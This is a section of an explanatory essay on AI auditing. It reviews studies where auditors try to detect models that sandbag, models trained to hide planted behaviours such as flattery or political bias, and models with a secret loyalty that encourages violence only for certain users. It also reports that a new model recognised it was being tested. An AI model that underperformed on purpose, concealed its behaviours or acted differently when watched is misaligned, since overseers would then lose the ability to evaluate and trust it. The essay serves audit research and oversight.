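In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute gave one team increasing access to five models and asked it to identify which were sandbagging, or performing worse on tests than they could. When the team could prompt the models and examine their internal activity, it classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal models. When it could also train the models, it identified a sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on one correct answer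 restored the sandbagging models' full performance but sometimes improved normal models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which allowed many more trials. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each model not to admit to its behavior. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses about the behavior was right.

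With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a second model to write many different prompts, then had the target model continue raw text, finish an answer the auditor had started, or write the user's side of a conversation. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models best trained not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them. This was partly because the agent often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence.

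*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer white-box method that trains language models to report behaviors they have learned. On the same 56 models, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The lead is small, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that current tools for examining a model's mechanisms do not clearly help auditing agents.

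Training data can reveal more than queries or weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of such conversations. None of the five black-box techniques tested detected the behavior unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best result was 17%.

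The researchers also had an AI model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations by how concerning they were. The model picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. At that share, a sample of 100 would include at least one planted example about 96% of the time. The planted examples openly encouraged extreme acts, and subtler ones would be harder to spot.

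Researchers planted the faults in all these experiments, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviors may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves recognizable traces in a model. If so, white-box tools might do even worse on natural faults.

Black-box tools have a different weakness on the newest commercial models, which often recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that Apollo's tests were "somewhat useless" because the model was aware of being tested, as the news site Transformer put it in September 2026.

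### Which access suits which question

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes matching access to the level of confidence an audit should provide. A few weeks with API access and some internal information would be enough for limited assurance, while high assurance would require several years with white-box access. That makes sense for a broad review of an AI company, but an auditor with one specific question can request only the access needed to answer it.

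| Question | Most useful access | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat groups unequally? | Black-box access for paired tests, and records of real decisions | Why it does so |
| Does it fail in rare cases? | Weights to search for failures, and training data to look for warning signs | Whether other failures exist |
| What causes a known fault? | Code, weights and configuration, with permission to change them and rerun the system | Whether anyone intended it |
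| Did anyone intend it? | Internal documents, records of changes, and interviews | How many people it affected |
| How can the owner repair it? | Code, weights and training data, then black-box tests of the repaired system | Side effects that the tests don't cover |

Cen and Alur generally favor black-box audits but acknowledge that these audits can't reveal developers' intentions or show whether developers followed good practice. Source code is only somewhat better for this purpose. The DNA program's code showed exactly which data the program discarded, but the lab's reasons came out through sworn statements and records requests. Matthews and colleagues concluded that the lab had made a sloppy fix, and found no evidence that it had deliberately disadvantaged defendants.

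Knowing the cause of a fault can also make it possible to correct past decisions. The Alcotest sometimes gave wrong results after a third sample. Because the programmer could explain the error, the New Jersey court ordered the state to recalculate each result from the six printed readings. Without that explanation, the court might have had to throw out every test with a third sample.
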